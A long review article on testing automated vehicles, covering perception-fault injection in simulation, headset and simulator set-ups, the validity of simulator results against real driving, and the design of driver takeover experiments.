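In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) inserted faults between perception, which works out what is on the road, and control, which decides what to do about it. They call any false perception a "hallucination", whatever its cause, such as a dirty lens, bad calibration or an overloaded processor. Their approach needs no model of any particular sensor, so other teams could use it with different software.

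1. OpenDS, an open-source driving simulator, runs the traffic and supplies the true position of every vehicle.
2. A stand-in for perception removes whatever the car could not see from its position and adds ordinary measurement error.
3. The injection module alters the result.
4. A simple control program predicts when the intersection will be empty, picks the nearest gap the car can reach within the speed limit, and sets the throttle and brake.
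5. OpenDS moves the car, and the loop starts again. Each pass takes about 14.5 milliseconds.

All the runs use one scenario. The automated car starts 250 metres from an intersection without traffic lights and has to cross a one-way street. Five cars with right of way start 270 metres from the intersection and accelerate to 54 km/h. A run ends when the automated car gets across, collides or stops permanently.

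The researchers varied the type of false perception, its settings, the probability that it would occur (from 1% to 50%) and whether it was intermittent or permanent. They ran each of the 200 combinations about 50 times. Including the baseline runs, in which the module was off, they had 18,356 valid simulations. The table compares the odds of a collision (the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without) with the odds in the baseline runs.

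| False perception | What the module does | Odds of collision relative to baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | Removes one of the first three crossing cars | 5.2 (3.9–6.9) |
| Blind region | Removes every car within a strip of the view to the left | 4.9 (3.7–6.5) |
| Angular drift | Rotates the perceived positions by 5° to 25° | 2.5 (1.9–3.3) |
| Phantom | Adds a car that does not exist | 2.2 (1.5–3.2) |
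| Latency | Delays the information by 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.8 (1.1–2.8) |
| Linear drift | Multiplies every car's distance from the intersection by a random number between 0 and 2 | 1.5 (0.7–2.7) |

Overall, injecting false perceptions roughly tripled the odds of a crash. The crash rate, calculated from the published statistics, was about 1.3% in baseline runs and about 4% in the others. The odds did not change measurably when the probability of a false perception was 1% or 5%, but they were 8.5 times the baseline at 50%. One would expect this pattern if the false perceptions caused the crashes.

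The ranking depends heavily on the layout of this intersection. Rotating the perceived positions 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, while none of the leftward rotations had a measurable effect. Hiding the first crossing car, or adding a phantom in its place, multiplied the odds by 6.1. Doing the same with the third car reduced them to about a quarter of the baseline. The ranking might be different on a motorway, where braking for a phantom could cause a rear-end crash.

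The results for near misses are harder to trust. Nascimento and colleagues report that with injection switched on, the car passed other vehicles 1.60 metres closer on average than the baseline of 8.62 metres. But the reduction was almost the same at a 1% probability of injection (1.62 metres) as at 50% (1.77 metres). In the permanent mode, the program decided once per run whether to inject anything, and the five probabilities average 18%, so about 82% of those runs contained no false perception. If the runs without one had matched the baseline, the average for the whole group could not have fallen below 7.0 metres, but the reported average is 6.89. Something besides the false perceptions must have differed between the baseline runs and the runs with injection switched on. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many faults took effect.

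Neither the perception nor the control program came from a real vehicle, so the experiment shows that the method can expose weaknesses but not how any car on sale would behave. A headset study could still use the six types as a list of possible causes of failure.

### What engineers gain from being inside the scene

An engineer in the driver's seat can judge things that are hard to tell from a log, such as whether the hazard was visible or whether the braking felt abrupt. Autocar's *Under the skin*, a magazine column on driver-assistance technology, describes engineers driving the simulated car to check that the assistance works before they repeat the test on the same stretch of real road.

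People also notice mistakes that an automated check wasn't written to find. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) examined a common check that fails a simulated car only when it leaves its lane, so a car that runs a red light in its own lane passes. Fifty people watched simulated drives and rated how safe they were. Their ratings generally matched the check's results, but their comments included faults the check would miss, such as a car ignoring stop signs.

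The same study found no significant difference in safety ratings between a headset and an ordinary screen. This is weak evidence about debugging, because participants always used the screen first and were rating safety rather than looking for faults. Still, it suggests that much of the benefit comes from having a person watch, with or without a headset.

*Seeing What the Vehicle Sees* (Islam, Shafin and Kabir, 2026) connects a small robot car to a Meta Quest 3S headset. The robot follows lanes and recognises traffic signs with its own camera. In the headset, a virtual car copies the robot's movements, and a screen on its dashboard shows the live camera picture beside the robot's current decision, such as "STOP".

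Islam and colleagues tested the link in 20 laps of about 70 seconds each. The robot's movements took 30 milliseconds on average to reach the headset application, and the virtual car's progress along the route differed from the robot's by 2.3%. The dashboard correctly displayed every monitored decision, but "correctly" means only that the display matched the robot's decision, even if the robot had misread a sign. An engineer could spot such an error by comparing the picture with the decision, but the display was built for passengers and has not yet been tested with people.

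In *Analyze Drivers' Intervention Behavior During Autonomous Driving*, Xu (2023) studied when people intervene. Xu linked a headset to VISSIM, a traffic simulator, and trained a simulated car on 500 computer-generated trajectories and 46 human drives. In 48 experiments, six people working in pairs rode through copies of real Melbourne roads and were told to intervene whenever they thought it necessary. They intervened mostly in fog and only in heavy traffic, and less often in rain or snow than in fine weather. Xu attributes the lower rate in rain and snow to the car's lower speed in bad weather.

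The car's accident rate in simulation was close to zero, so an intervention mostly marked a point where the person wanted more caution than the car's software applied. Interventions are useful for finding where drivers and automation disagree, but poor for finding faults. Xu also concludes that people step in once a scene's danger score reaches 0.65, while the car slows only from 0.72. The published results don't support this, because in the scene that scored 0.65 the car slowed and neither participant intervened.

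Neither Islam and colleagues nor Xu compared the headset with logs or screens, so neither showed that people find faults faster with it. There is also little evidence from other work. *AutoVis* (Jansen, Segschneider and colleagues, 2023) describes software that lets analysts replay a driving study in a headset while a linked desktop view shows the combined data. In robotics, *Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) found five papers that used virtual or augmented reality for debugging. *What you see is (not) what you get* (2023) proposed an experiment to compare a headset with a screen for correcting a robot's perception errors, and noted that very few direct comparisons existed.

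A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant faults in a set of recorded drives, have some engineers review them with the headset and others review the same drives with the usual logs and video, and compare how many faults each group found per hour. Until someone does this, a team should treat a headset as an addition to its logs.

### Recording how people drive in simulated accidents

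People driving in a headset can also provide data for later software tests. Recordings of real traffic contain few dangerous events, so a model trained on them has few examples of how people act just before a crash. *TRAVERSE* (2024) describes an early attempt to collect such examples. Participants wear a Meta Quest Pro and drive with a gaming wheel and pedals. After a practice drive, they go through eight accident scenarios of one to three minutes each, taken from NHTSA's list of typical situations before a crash. The SUMO traffic simulator moves the other vehicles, which react to the participant, and two people can drive in the same scene.

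The system records the car's position, steering and braking, as well as where the driver looks and how wide open the driver's eyes are. Another team could use such recordings to make the human-driven cars in a software test swerve and brake as people do to avoid a collision, and to build a reference driver.

The published evaluation tested only the simulator, not any driving software. Thirty-one people spent five minutes in it and five in DReyeVR, an existing headset simulator based on CARLA, then rated both. They preferred the new one on eight of nine criteria, including realism and ease of control. Ratings for the ninth, the quality of the traffic simulation, did not differ significantly. Participants found the simulator convincing, but the ratings don't show that people drive in it as they would before a real crash. Like the drivers in the silent-failure studies, participants were probably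 expecting trouble. They were also driving manually, so the recordings don't show how a level 2 driver would react after watching the car steer itself.

### Common mistakes and their signs

- The fault is one that no real system would produce. Linear drift in the intersection experiment could double every car's distance, or shrink it to nothing, by the same factor for a whole run, and it is hard to think of a sensor problem that would do that. The usual sign is that nobody on the team can name a cause, or that participants describe the event as a glitch. Writing down the cause before building the fault prevents most of these cases.

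- The test breaks instead of the car. When Yuan and Kurdahi asked a language model to write fault tests in one attempt, only 68% of the tests for one system compiled, and 81% of those ran to the end, so about 55% were usable. Many of the rest had overlapping vehicles or traffic that could not move. Further training on corrected examples raised the usable share to about 89%. Crashes in the first second of a run, or cars that never start, point to this problem.

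- The other traffic doesn't react. In one of the *CaRL* crashes, a car ran a red light at high speed and hit the automated car from behind without responding to it. If many collisions involve vehicles that never brake, the simulation has probably made the automated system look worse than it is.

- The injected fault does nothing. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no measurable effect on collisions at the intersection, and a 1% chance of a permanent fault leaves almost every run untouched. Such results look like evidence of a robust car. Logging each moment at which the fault was active shows whether the car coped with it or never met it.

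- The simulated sensor is too clean. Rendered images may lack the glare, dirt and blur that confuse a real camera. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety* (2024) compared openpilot in pure software simulation with openpilot in a real car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which the wheels turn while the car stays still. Many runs with the real car ended in a collision or near-collision, including a dangerous case that the software-only runs would have missed. A nearly perfect record in simulation that collapses after mild image distortion is a warning sign.

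- The version differs from the one on the road. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) tested openpilot 0.8.9, although the 2025 experiment with the simulated driver had already used 0.9.7 as the latest stable release. An old version is fine for demonstrating a method, but its failures may no longer exist, and newer ones won't appear. The mismatch shows when a failure disappears or changes on the current release. Teams should record the version of both the driving software and the simulator with every result, and rerun important failures after each update.

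## Choosing a simulator and checking it against real driving

Once the simulated car fails reliably, the team has to decide what the driver will sit in and look at. The same scripted failure can run on a headset worn in an office chair or in a full cabin on a moving platform, but drivers will see and feel different things in each, and some of those differences will affect the results.

### Five set-ups compared

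The dollar figures in the table are Aldoski's estimates. A stand-alone headset draws the scene itself, while the other headsets rely on a separate computer.

| Set-up | Cost | View | Forces the driver feels | Controls | Sickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone headset | $400–1,500 for a consumer headset | About 110° at once, all round by turning the head | None | Hand-held controllers, or a gaming wheel and pedals | High for a simulator |
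| Headset with wheel, pedals and computer | Headset and a powerful workstation | As above | None | Real wheel and pedals, and a real dashboard in mixed reality | High for a simulator |
| Projection or screens around a fixed cabin | High, and it needs its own room | About 135–160° ahead | None, or some vibration | Complete real cabin | Usually lower than in a headset |
| Moving platform | $100,000–500,000 or more | From one monitor to a full dome | Reduced and brief | Often a real cabin | Depends on how well motion and picture match |
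| Headset in a moving car | A car, a second driver and a quiet road or track | About 110° at once | Real | Real in principle, though safety rules can prevent it | Between a seated headset and an ordinary car ride |

*DriveSimQuest* (Chidambaram, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that runs entirely on a Meta Quest Pro, with a Logitech wheel and pedals. It needs no workstation or room-tracking equipment, and it records gaze, hand and body movements and 70 measures of facial expression. The researchers accepted plainer graphics than a connected computer could draw in exchange for easy set-up and full use of the headset's sensors. They have yet to run a thorough study with drivers.

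There is reason to doubt Chidambaram and colleagues' suggestion that researchers could see a driver's fear in the tracked face. Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, put 32 people through simulated automated drives, some with a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. Of the 24 people whose faces they could analyse, 15 showed no detectable reaction to the pedestrian. The software classified eight of the other nine as happy, and fear was never the dominant expression. Face tracking is therefore a poor reason to choose one headset over another.

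In mixed reality, the road is virtual but the driver sees a real cabin through cameras on the headset. *MRDRIVE* (Ebel, Miazga and colleagues, 2026) combines a Varjo XR-3 headset with real seats, a wheel, pedals and a 17-inch touchscreen. Takeover studies often need a real cabin because the driver may be using the touchscreen when asked to take over, and pressing a virtual button takes a different amount of time from pressing a real one. The real and virtual parts have to line up to within a centimetre, which took a good deal of trial and error. Even with a top-range graphics card, the system ran at only 40 to 60 frames a second. Ebel and colleagues piloted the simulator with two participants and have yet to compare it with real driving.

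A cabin surrounded by screens avoids the alignment problem. Drivers see their own hands and can wear glasses, which excluded people from the Delft experiment. Moving platforms vary much more. Van Elburg and colleagues mounted a chair and one 34-inch monitor on six motorised legs and replayed motion they had measured in a car on a test track. *Lane departure on combined curves* used Tongji University's simulator, a dome that holds a complete Renault and can slide 20 metres along one axis and 5 metres along the other.

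Motion is the most expensive feature of a simulator, but drivers may not value it much. In a survey in *Evaluation of Driver's Reaction Time Measured in Driving Simulator*, drivers rated cabin movement and vibration as the least important improvements to realism, well behind graphics and the way the car behaved. The survey only shows what feels real to drivers, who can find a simulator convincing and still brake quite differently in it than in a real car.

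Using a headset in a moving car exposes the driver to real forces at low cost. Volvo's test drivers have driven at highway speed wearing a mixed-reality headset, according to AVNetwork's *Future Vision*. They saw the real road with virtual features added, so this method is better suited to testing displays and warnings than to staging a crash.

Michigan Engineering's *Mcity opens for remote testing of autonomous vehicle technologies* (2024) describes a hybrid of these approaches, in which a person in a simulator drives a real car by remote control at the University of Michigan's Mcity track. The Autopian's *How Michigan's State-Of-The-Art Facility Lets You Test Real Autonomous Car Remotely* (2024) reports on a demonstration in which the car drove itself among computer-generated vehicles and stopped behind a virtual broken-down truck. A remote driver then took over, steered round the truck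 and handed control back.

Students working with the carmaker Stellantis used the track for a takeover demonstration that Mcity (2026) calls "Seconds to Impact". At a symposium in June 2026, participants wore headsets while controlling the real car remotely, and had to take over when it met an unexpected hazard. The university's transportation research institute reports in *IEEE IV26 Symposium Brings the World's Automation Researchers to Detroit* (UMTRI, 2026) that the researchers were comparing visual, audio and combined alerts. The announcements give no response times. The method lets researchers test a real car's behaviour without putting anyone in danger, but the driver sits elsewhere and doesn't feel the car's motion.

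### Headset or screens, laboratory or road

Zou, O'Hern and colleagues, in *On-road Virtual Reality Autonomous Vehicle (VRAV) Simulator*, separated the effect of the headset from the effect of real motion. Twenty-eight people rode with and without a headset, both in a car and in a laboratory. They did both car rides on one day and both laboratory rides on another, a week apart, and half started with the car.

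The route was a one-kilometre stretch of road beside Monash University in Australia, with a roundabout and speed humps. In the car, participants sat in the front passenger seat while a human driver, hidden behind a partition, acted as the automation. With the headset on, they saw a virtual copy of the road and felt the real humps as they crossed the virtual ones. In the laboratory, they saw the same virtual road in the headset or on three screens.

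| Average rating | Car, headset | Car, no headset | Laboratory, headset | Laboratory, screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of physical space (out of 5) | 3.63 | 3.90 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| Naturalness (out of 5) | 4.01 | 4.55 | 3.85 | 3.35 |
| Realism (out of 10) | 7.29 | not asked | 7.46 | 4.96 |
| Mental demand (out of 100) | 21.0 | 15.8 | 24.6 | 17.6 |
| Simulator sickness score | 9.75 | 4.14 | 14.5 | 5.87 |

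In the laboratory, the headset made the drive feel much more real than the desktop screens did, but in a real car it made the ride feel slightly less natural than looking out of the window. Riding in the car raised the scores for physical space and naturalness, although participants rated the headset about equally realistic in the car and in the laboratory. A team that can afford only one improvement over desktop screens would get most of the gain in perceived realism from a headset.

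The participants were passengers throughout. Zou and colleagues left out the steering wheel and brake in the car because they would have covered the passenger airbag, and local law would have required a mounting that collapsed in a crash. The study therefore shows how the four set-ups feel, but not how people drive in them.

### Sickness and the drivers who are left

Simulator sickness usually arises when a person sees motion without feeling it. *Determinants of self-efficacy of driving behavior among young adults in the UAE* lists dizziness, drowsiness, headache and nausea among the symptoms. They tend to come on after long exposure, and drivers over 70 are more susceptible.

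The Monash scores fit that explanation. The headset caused worse symptoms in the laboratory, where participants felt no motion, than in the car. All the averages were low and nobody had to stop, but Zou and colleagues had turned away anyone with a history of motion sickness or simulator sickness. Scores also varied widely between people, so a low average can include a few who felt quite ill.

Excluding people in advance and losing them partway through both change the sample. Suppose 40 drivers start a study, eight drop out feeling sick, and four of the remaining 32 fail to avoid the hazard. The observed failure rate is 12.5%, but the rate for all 40 would be 30% if every dropout would have failed and 10% if none would have. These losses probably make drivers look better than they are, because older people are more likely to feel sick and, on average, react more slowly.

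Sickness can also bias a comparison between two conditions. If a winding road makes more people drop out than a straight one, the drivers who finish the winding road will be less prone to sickness than those who finish the straight one. Reporting the dropouts for each condition lets readers spot this problem. Drivers who stay but feel queasy may also turn their heads less, which would look like poor mirror checking.

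Short drives reduce sickness, but a study of drivers lulled by an hour of uneventful automation needs long ones. For such a study, a fixed cabin with screens is probably a better choice than a headset, even though it feels less real. No set-up prevents sickness entirely. The Tongji simulator's sickness test allowed up to 25% of participants to have symptoms.

### What drivers see and feel differently

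People tend to judge distances in a headset as shorter than they are, although newer headsets have reduced the error. The error affects the gap drivers leave, the gap they accept when pulling out, and when they start braking. A driver who thinks the car ahead is closer than it is will brake earlier than on the road and so look safer. Judgements of the time left before a collision should be less affected, because an approaching object still grows in the view at the correct rate.

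Drivers in simulators can underestimate their speed and so often drive faster than they would on a real road. *Research on the effectiveness of a intersection risk warning system* compared a real intersection with a virtual copy and found that speeds rose and fell in the same places but were slightly higher overall in the simulator. Small differences matter in an emergency because, at the braking rate in the earlier examples, a car needs about six more metres to stop from 113 km/h than from 108 km/h. The error has no effect while the automation sets the speed, but it returns as soon as the driver takes over.

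A simulator that doesn't move the driver distorts braking and steering most. On the road, a driver feels how hard the car is slowing and eases off the pedal accordingly. In a fixed seat, the driver has only the picture to go by, so brake pressure and steering movements are unreliable measures. Some silent failures may also be harder to notice than in a real car, where a driver may feel needless braking or a sideways drift before seeing it.

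Even a motion platform reproduces only part of the force a driver would feel on the road. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a recommendation to reproduce about 50–60% of real motion, because people may underestimate speed in a virtual scene. Platforms also have limited travel. A dome with 20 metres of travel could reproduce full braking at 7.59 m/s² for about 1.6 seconds before it had to slow down, whereas a real stop from 108 km/h at that rate takes about four seconds. Most platforms make up the difference by tilting the cabin so that gravity pulls the driver forward.

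Delay between the driver's movement and the picture makes steering less steady, so the car weaves. It also adds to every measured response time. If the hazard appears on the display 50 milliseconds after the computer logs it, every driver seems 50 milliseconds slower. That error cancels out when researchers compare two conditions on the same equipment, but it remains in any response time they quote for real drivers. In remote driving, the camera, video compression and display all add to the delay of the network link, which is claimed to be about 9 milliseconds for the Mcity track's 5G link.

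Limited resolution hides distant hazards. The headset at Monash had 640 pixels across a 110° view, or about six per degree. A motorcycle 0.8 metres wide and 100 metres away covers a little under half a degree, so it would have been fewer than three pixels wide. If a study used that headset to test whether drivers notice motorcycles, its results would mostly reflect the display's resolution. The laboratory screens had about 28 pixels per degree, almost five times as many, but participants still rated the headset as more realistic. Current headsets are much sharper, but a team should make the same calculation for its smallest hazard before buying one.

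Finally, drivers in a simulator know they can't be hurt, so they may respond less urgently and look away from the road more readily while the automation is on. *VR Human-Centric Winter Lane Detection* cites earlier work in which heart rates were higher in real driving than in simulation, which suggests that real driving is more stressful.

### Relative and absolute validity in numbers

One drug experiment shows that a simulator can be valid for some measures and not for others. *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance* tested the same people on the road and in a simulator, after a placebo and after each of two doses of dronabinol, a synthetic form of the main active compound in cannabis. The table gives the averages for the placebo and the higher dose.

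| Measure | Road, placebo | Road, 20 mg | Simulator, placebo | Simulator, 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving within the lane (cm) | 19.6 | 22.1 | 20.3 | 23.3 |
| Delay in following the lead car's speed changes (s) | 2.75 | 3.20 | 2.29 | 2.73 |
| Strength of response to those changes (1 = exact copy) | 1.22 | 1.30 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

Weaving comes close to absolute validity, because the placebo values differ by less than a centimetre and the drug increased weaving both on the road and in the simulator. The delay has relative validity at this dose. Drivers were about half a second quicker in the simulator, but the drug slowed them by 0.45 seconds on the road and 0.44 in the simulator. At the lower dose the match was much worse, as the delay rose by 0.95 seconds on the road and 0.12 in the simulator. On these figures, the strength of the response has neither kind of validity, because it was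 lower in the simulator and the drug changed it slightly in the opposite direction to the change on the road.

The published statistics imply 20 drivers for weaving and only 11 or 12 for car following, so chance could explain part of these patterns. Small samples are a particular problem for claims of absolute validity, which researchers usually make when they find no statistically significant difference between simulator and road. Groeger and Murphy point out in *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions* that a study may find no difference because it had too few drivers to detect one. A better approach is to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check that the data rule out a difference that large.

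### Takeover times in simulators and real cars

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared takeovers in a simulator with takeovers on British motorways. At the University of Southampton, 26 people drove a simulator made up of a complete Jaguar and a 140° projected view. Twelve others drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on the M40 and M42, with a safety driver beside them. A recorded voice asked drivers in both groups to give up or resume control every 30 to 45 seconds. The requests were not urgent, and drivers were to comply only when they felt it was safe.

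The median time to resume control was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds in the Tesla. At the motorway limit of 70 mph, a car travels about 46 metres in the extra 1.48 seconds. The slowest responses were 25.75 seconds in the simulator and 15.41 seconds on the road.

Eriksson and colleagues concluded that the simulator lacked absolute validity but had strong relative validity, because the two sets of times had a correlation of 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, although they matched drivers by age, sex and experience, they sorted each set of times from fastest to slowest before correlating them, and two sorted lists nearly always rise together. The correlation shows that the times were spread out in a similar way, but not that the simulator predicts in which situation drivers will be slower.

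One comparison in the study bears more directly on relative validity, and it went in opposite directions in the simulator and the Tesla. Drivers in the simulator took longer to resume control than to hand it over (4.56 against 4.20 seconds), while drivers in the Tesla were slightly quicker to resume it (3.08 against 3.18 seconds). Both differences are small.

The equipment and the drivers also differed. Simulator drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen, while Tesla drivers could use a stalk, the brake or the wheel. The Tesla drivers had used driver assistance before and had received extra training for insurance purposes. Eriksson and colleagues think these differences explain less of the gap than the road does, since earlier comparisons of in-car tasks found effects of similar size.

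Wintersberger, Schartmüller and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Imminent Take-Over Requests With Real Automation on a Test Track*, studied urgent requests to take over a car that was actually driving itself. Each of the 22 participants received four requests, after either reading on a handheld device or doing a listening task. They responded significantly faster than people in published simulator studies. The type of task hardly changed their reaction times, but drivers who had been reading controlled the car worse and got into more dangerous situations. Wintersberger and colleagues suggest that researchers should look beyond reaction times to how well drivers understand the scene and control the car.

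The comparison used other researchers' simulator experiments, so the scenarios and instructions differed, and drivers expect a takeover by the time they face their fourth. Still, both studies found quicker responses in real cars. Simulator takeover times are probably too long, but these two studies don't show by how much in an emergency.

In Groeger and Murphy's study, thirty drivers completed seven tasks, such as following a car and reacting to a pedestrian, in both a full-size simulator and a desktop version. They also drove a real route with an expert examiner who recorded their errors. Results from the two simulators largely agreed, but they had little relation to errors on the road. This may be partly because the examiner also marked things like mirror use and signalling, which the simulator tasks didn't measure. Still, the result shows that agreement between two simulators can't replace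 a comparison with real driving.

### What the reviews found

In *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, Wynne, Beanland and Salmon collected 44 studies that compared simulated driving directly with driving on a road. The simulator reached absolute or relative validity in about half of the studies and produced invalid results in a third. The studies measured average speed, variation in speed, lane position, errors and overall performance. More elaborate simulators were not reliably more valid, so paying for a moving platform may not improve validity.

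An earlier review, *Simulator Validity* (Mullen, Charlton and colleagues, 2011), covered 33 studies. By Groeger and Murphy's count, only six showed absolute validity: three for speed, and one each for physiological responses, hazard ratings and brake reaction time. Most of the others showed relative validity for at least one measure, usually speed, lane position or timing. Mullen and colleagues consider relative validity enough for most research and training, but advise checking each simulator with the kind of drivers who will use it.

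These figures mostly come from people driving by hand. Good results for speed don't show that a simulator can test whether a supervising driver notices a silent failure. The published results may also be too favorable, because laboratories have little incentive to report that a simulator failed to match real driving.

### Matching the simulator to the conclusion

A team can work backwards from the conclusion it hopes to draw from the study. The table lists the closest evidence above for four common measures.

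| Measure | Closest evidence | What a simulator result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Speed or lane position | Both reviews, and the drug experiment for weaving | Comparisons, and sometimes actual values |
| Time to respond to a takeover request | Eriksson and colleagues, Wintersberger and colleagues | Cautious comparisons; actual values are probably too long |
| Braking and steering after a takeover | Wintersberger and colleagues, on a track only | Comparisons, preferably with some real motion |
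| Noticing a silent failure | None of these studies | Comparisons within the simulator |

1. Write the conclusion in one sentence and underline the measure it depends on. Decide whether the sentence compares conditions, which takes relative validity, or states a value, which takes absolute validity.

2. List what the driver must see, feel and touch to respond to the event, then choose the cheapest set-up that provides it. The Delft motorcycle scene needs a view over the shoulder and enough resolution to show the rider. A failure that the driver would normally feel through the seat needs motion.

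3. Look for a validation that matches on measure, task, equipment and drivers. The Tongji simulator passed checks of sickness, stopping within two metres of a line and judging the size of traffic signs, none of which concerns takeovers. Tomasevic, Horberry and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of a driving simulator for research into human factors issues*, evaluated a Monash simulator specifically for automated driving, with drives on the road and in the simulator. Borrowing a simulator with that kind of record may be wiser than building a new one. Drivers should match too. In a real-car simulator, *Be Yourself Driving* found that how recently licensed people had been driving explained more of their performance than gender did.

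4. If no suitable validation exists, run a mild version of the event on a closed track. Nobody can stage the dangerous version there, which is why the simulator is needed, but a planned takeover before a coned-off lane is safe. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, in *Automation Aftereffects*, had 17 people meet a road-work zone four times on a test track: twice while driving by hand, once after a short spell of automation and once after a long one. Running the same design in the simulator, with the same people, buttons and sounds, would show whether the differences between conditions match. Half the drivers should start on the track.

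5. Work out what the sample can prove. Suppose the difference between a person's simulator time and track time varies with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds. Seventeen people would then fix the average difference to within about 0.4 seconds either way, and 50 people to within about 0.23. The smaller study could reveal a gap of a second and a half, but it couldn't show that the two agree to within a quarter of a second.

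6. If a track is out of reach, limit the conclusion to comparisons and test how far any value would have to shift to change it. In the cut-in described earlier, a driver had to start braking within 2.2 seconds. If the median in a simulator is 2.5 seconds, more than half the drivers crash. If real drivers are half a second quicker, more than half escape. With no validation, the team should report both outcomes. It shouldn't subtract the 1.5 seconds from the motorway study, because those takeovers were unhurried and the two groups used different controls. Using the result in a safety claim would also require formal qualification of the whole virtual test environment.

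## Running drivers through an unexpected failure and measuring what they do

Once a team can reliably reproduce a failure in a suitable simulator, it can bring in drivers. But a driver who has experienced one failure watches for the next, and better equipment can't solve that problem.

Four experiments handle this problem differently. George et al. and Wang et al. put each driver through a series of silent failures. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) reports 304 takeovers by 104 people, some after a takeover request and some by choice. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) describes an experiment at Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt in Germany, meant to give courts reaction times for level 2 malfunctions, since expert witnesses have to judge whether a driver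 could have avoided a crash.

| Study | Drivers | Simulator | Events per driver | What drivers knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George and colleagues | 24 | Headset, fixed seat | 8 silent failures | The automation might cause collisions |
| Wang and colleagues | 48 | Wide projection, moving platform | 6 silent failures | One practice failure |
| Ansar and Farooq | 104 | Headset | About 3 takeovers | The procedure and the response required |
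| *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions* | 32 | Projection, moving cabin | 2 different malfunctions | Half had read about the system's limits |

### A session from recruitment to debriefing

Recruitment materials can reveal the failure in advance. Volunteers who see a poster asking them to "react to automation failures" will know what to watch for, so the poster can describe the study as "driving with assistance" instead. Withholding the study's purpose requires an ethics committee's approval, and researchers must explain it fully to participants afterwards.

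Recruitment also limits which drivers the results describe. Wang and colleagues required two years with a licence, 5,000 km of driving in the past year and some familiarity with driver assistance. The Ingolstadt researchers chose 16 people with experience of such systems and 16 without, and only included people aged 24 to 46 because older people react more slowly. The age limit makes the reaction times more uniform, but a court can't apply them to a 70-year-old driver.

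The briefing has to explain who is responsible for the driving and how to override the car, but it need not say that the car will fail. In Ingolstadt, the experienced drivers read a sheet, based on Volkswagen and Tesla manuals, that described the system's limits. This is about as much warning as a careful owner would get.

Next, drivers familiarise themselves with the controls. The Delft drivers did two practice runs steering by hand, then one with each of the two steering modes under test. Without practice, drivers may respond slowly at first only because the wheel feels strange. Wang and colleagues had drivers practise a failure, which evened out differences in experience but removed the surprise from the first measured event. Practising a routine takeover would have taught the controls without revealing the failure.

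Then the driver needs a stretch in which nothing goes wrong. The Ingolstadt drivers covered 8.7 km before the first malfunction, which takes at least five minutes at the 100 km/h limit. When the car left its lane, 29 of the 31 people using the automation had their hands off the wheel, on or between their knees. Five minutes can't reproduce months of trust, but it was enough to change how drivers sat, which matters a great deal in an emergency.

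Questionnaires after an event can explain why drivers behaved as they did, but they can also influence how drivers behave in later events. Wang and colleagues gave three after every event, covering awareness, trust and perceived safety, which reminded drivers of what the study was about. The Ingolstadt team waited until both events were over, so the questions could not affect the second event, but drivers had to answer from memory. The first question should be an open one about what happened, and a later one should ask whether the driver had expected it.

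### What each measure leaves out

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the takeover request to the driver's response, but they disagree about what counts as a response. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that some researchers measure to the moment a hand touches the wheel and others to the moment the driver deliberately starts to steer or brake. A common threshold is two degrees of steering or a tenth of the brake's travel. Wang and colleagues used ten degrees of steering, the Ingolstadt team used five, and Ansar and Farooq measured the time until the driver pulled a trigger behind the wheel. Takeover times from different experiments are therefore hard to compare.

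A silent failure comes with no takeover request, so the researchers have to choose when to start measuring reaction times. The Delft study started when the automation's steering force began to rise sharply, and the Ingolstadt study started when the left front tyre reached the centre line. If an alert driver could have seen a second earlier that the car was going wide, the Ingolstadt method makes every driver's reaction look a second quicker.

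A short takeover time isn't necessarily good, since a driver may grab the wheel at once and swerve into another car. Time to collision describes the danger more directly, but it ignores braking. In the earlier cut-in example, time to collision is 4.8 seconds, but the vehicles collide after 3.0 seconds. It also covers only one pair of vehicles. The Delft team calculated it for the motorcyclist, so a driver who avoided the motorcycle by steering towards an oncoming car could still score well.

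Collision rate is the measure closest to what people care about, but it is imprecise in small studies. If two of 20 drivers crash, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Showing that a warning halves the rate from 20% to 10% would take about 200 drivers in each group. Collision rate also doesn't distinguish a scraped mirror from a head-on crash.

Eye tracking can show whether a driver looked at the hazard, but not how the driver interpreted it. None of the four experiments used gaze as an outcome, so they provide little evidence about why drivers missed a failure.

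Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of how well a takeover went, including sideways acceleration, workload and comfort, and found no accepted standard. A team that records a dozen of them will probably find one that favours its product, so it should name the main measure before testing begins.

### A driver can be surprised only once

Drivers react faster when they expect to have to brake. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* cites a German review of 160 sources, which puts the time to react by braking at about 0.7 seconds for drivers who expect to brake and 1.0 to 1.5 seconds for drivers surprised by the event. These figures are for manual driving.

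Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers took over faster on average when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.

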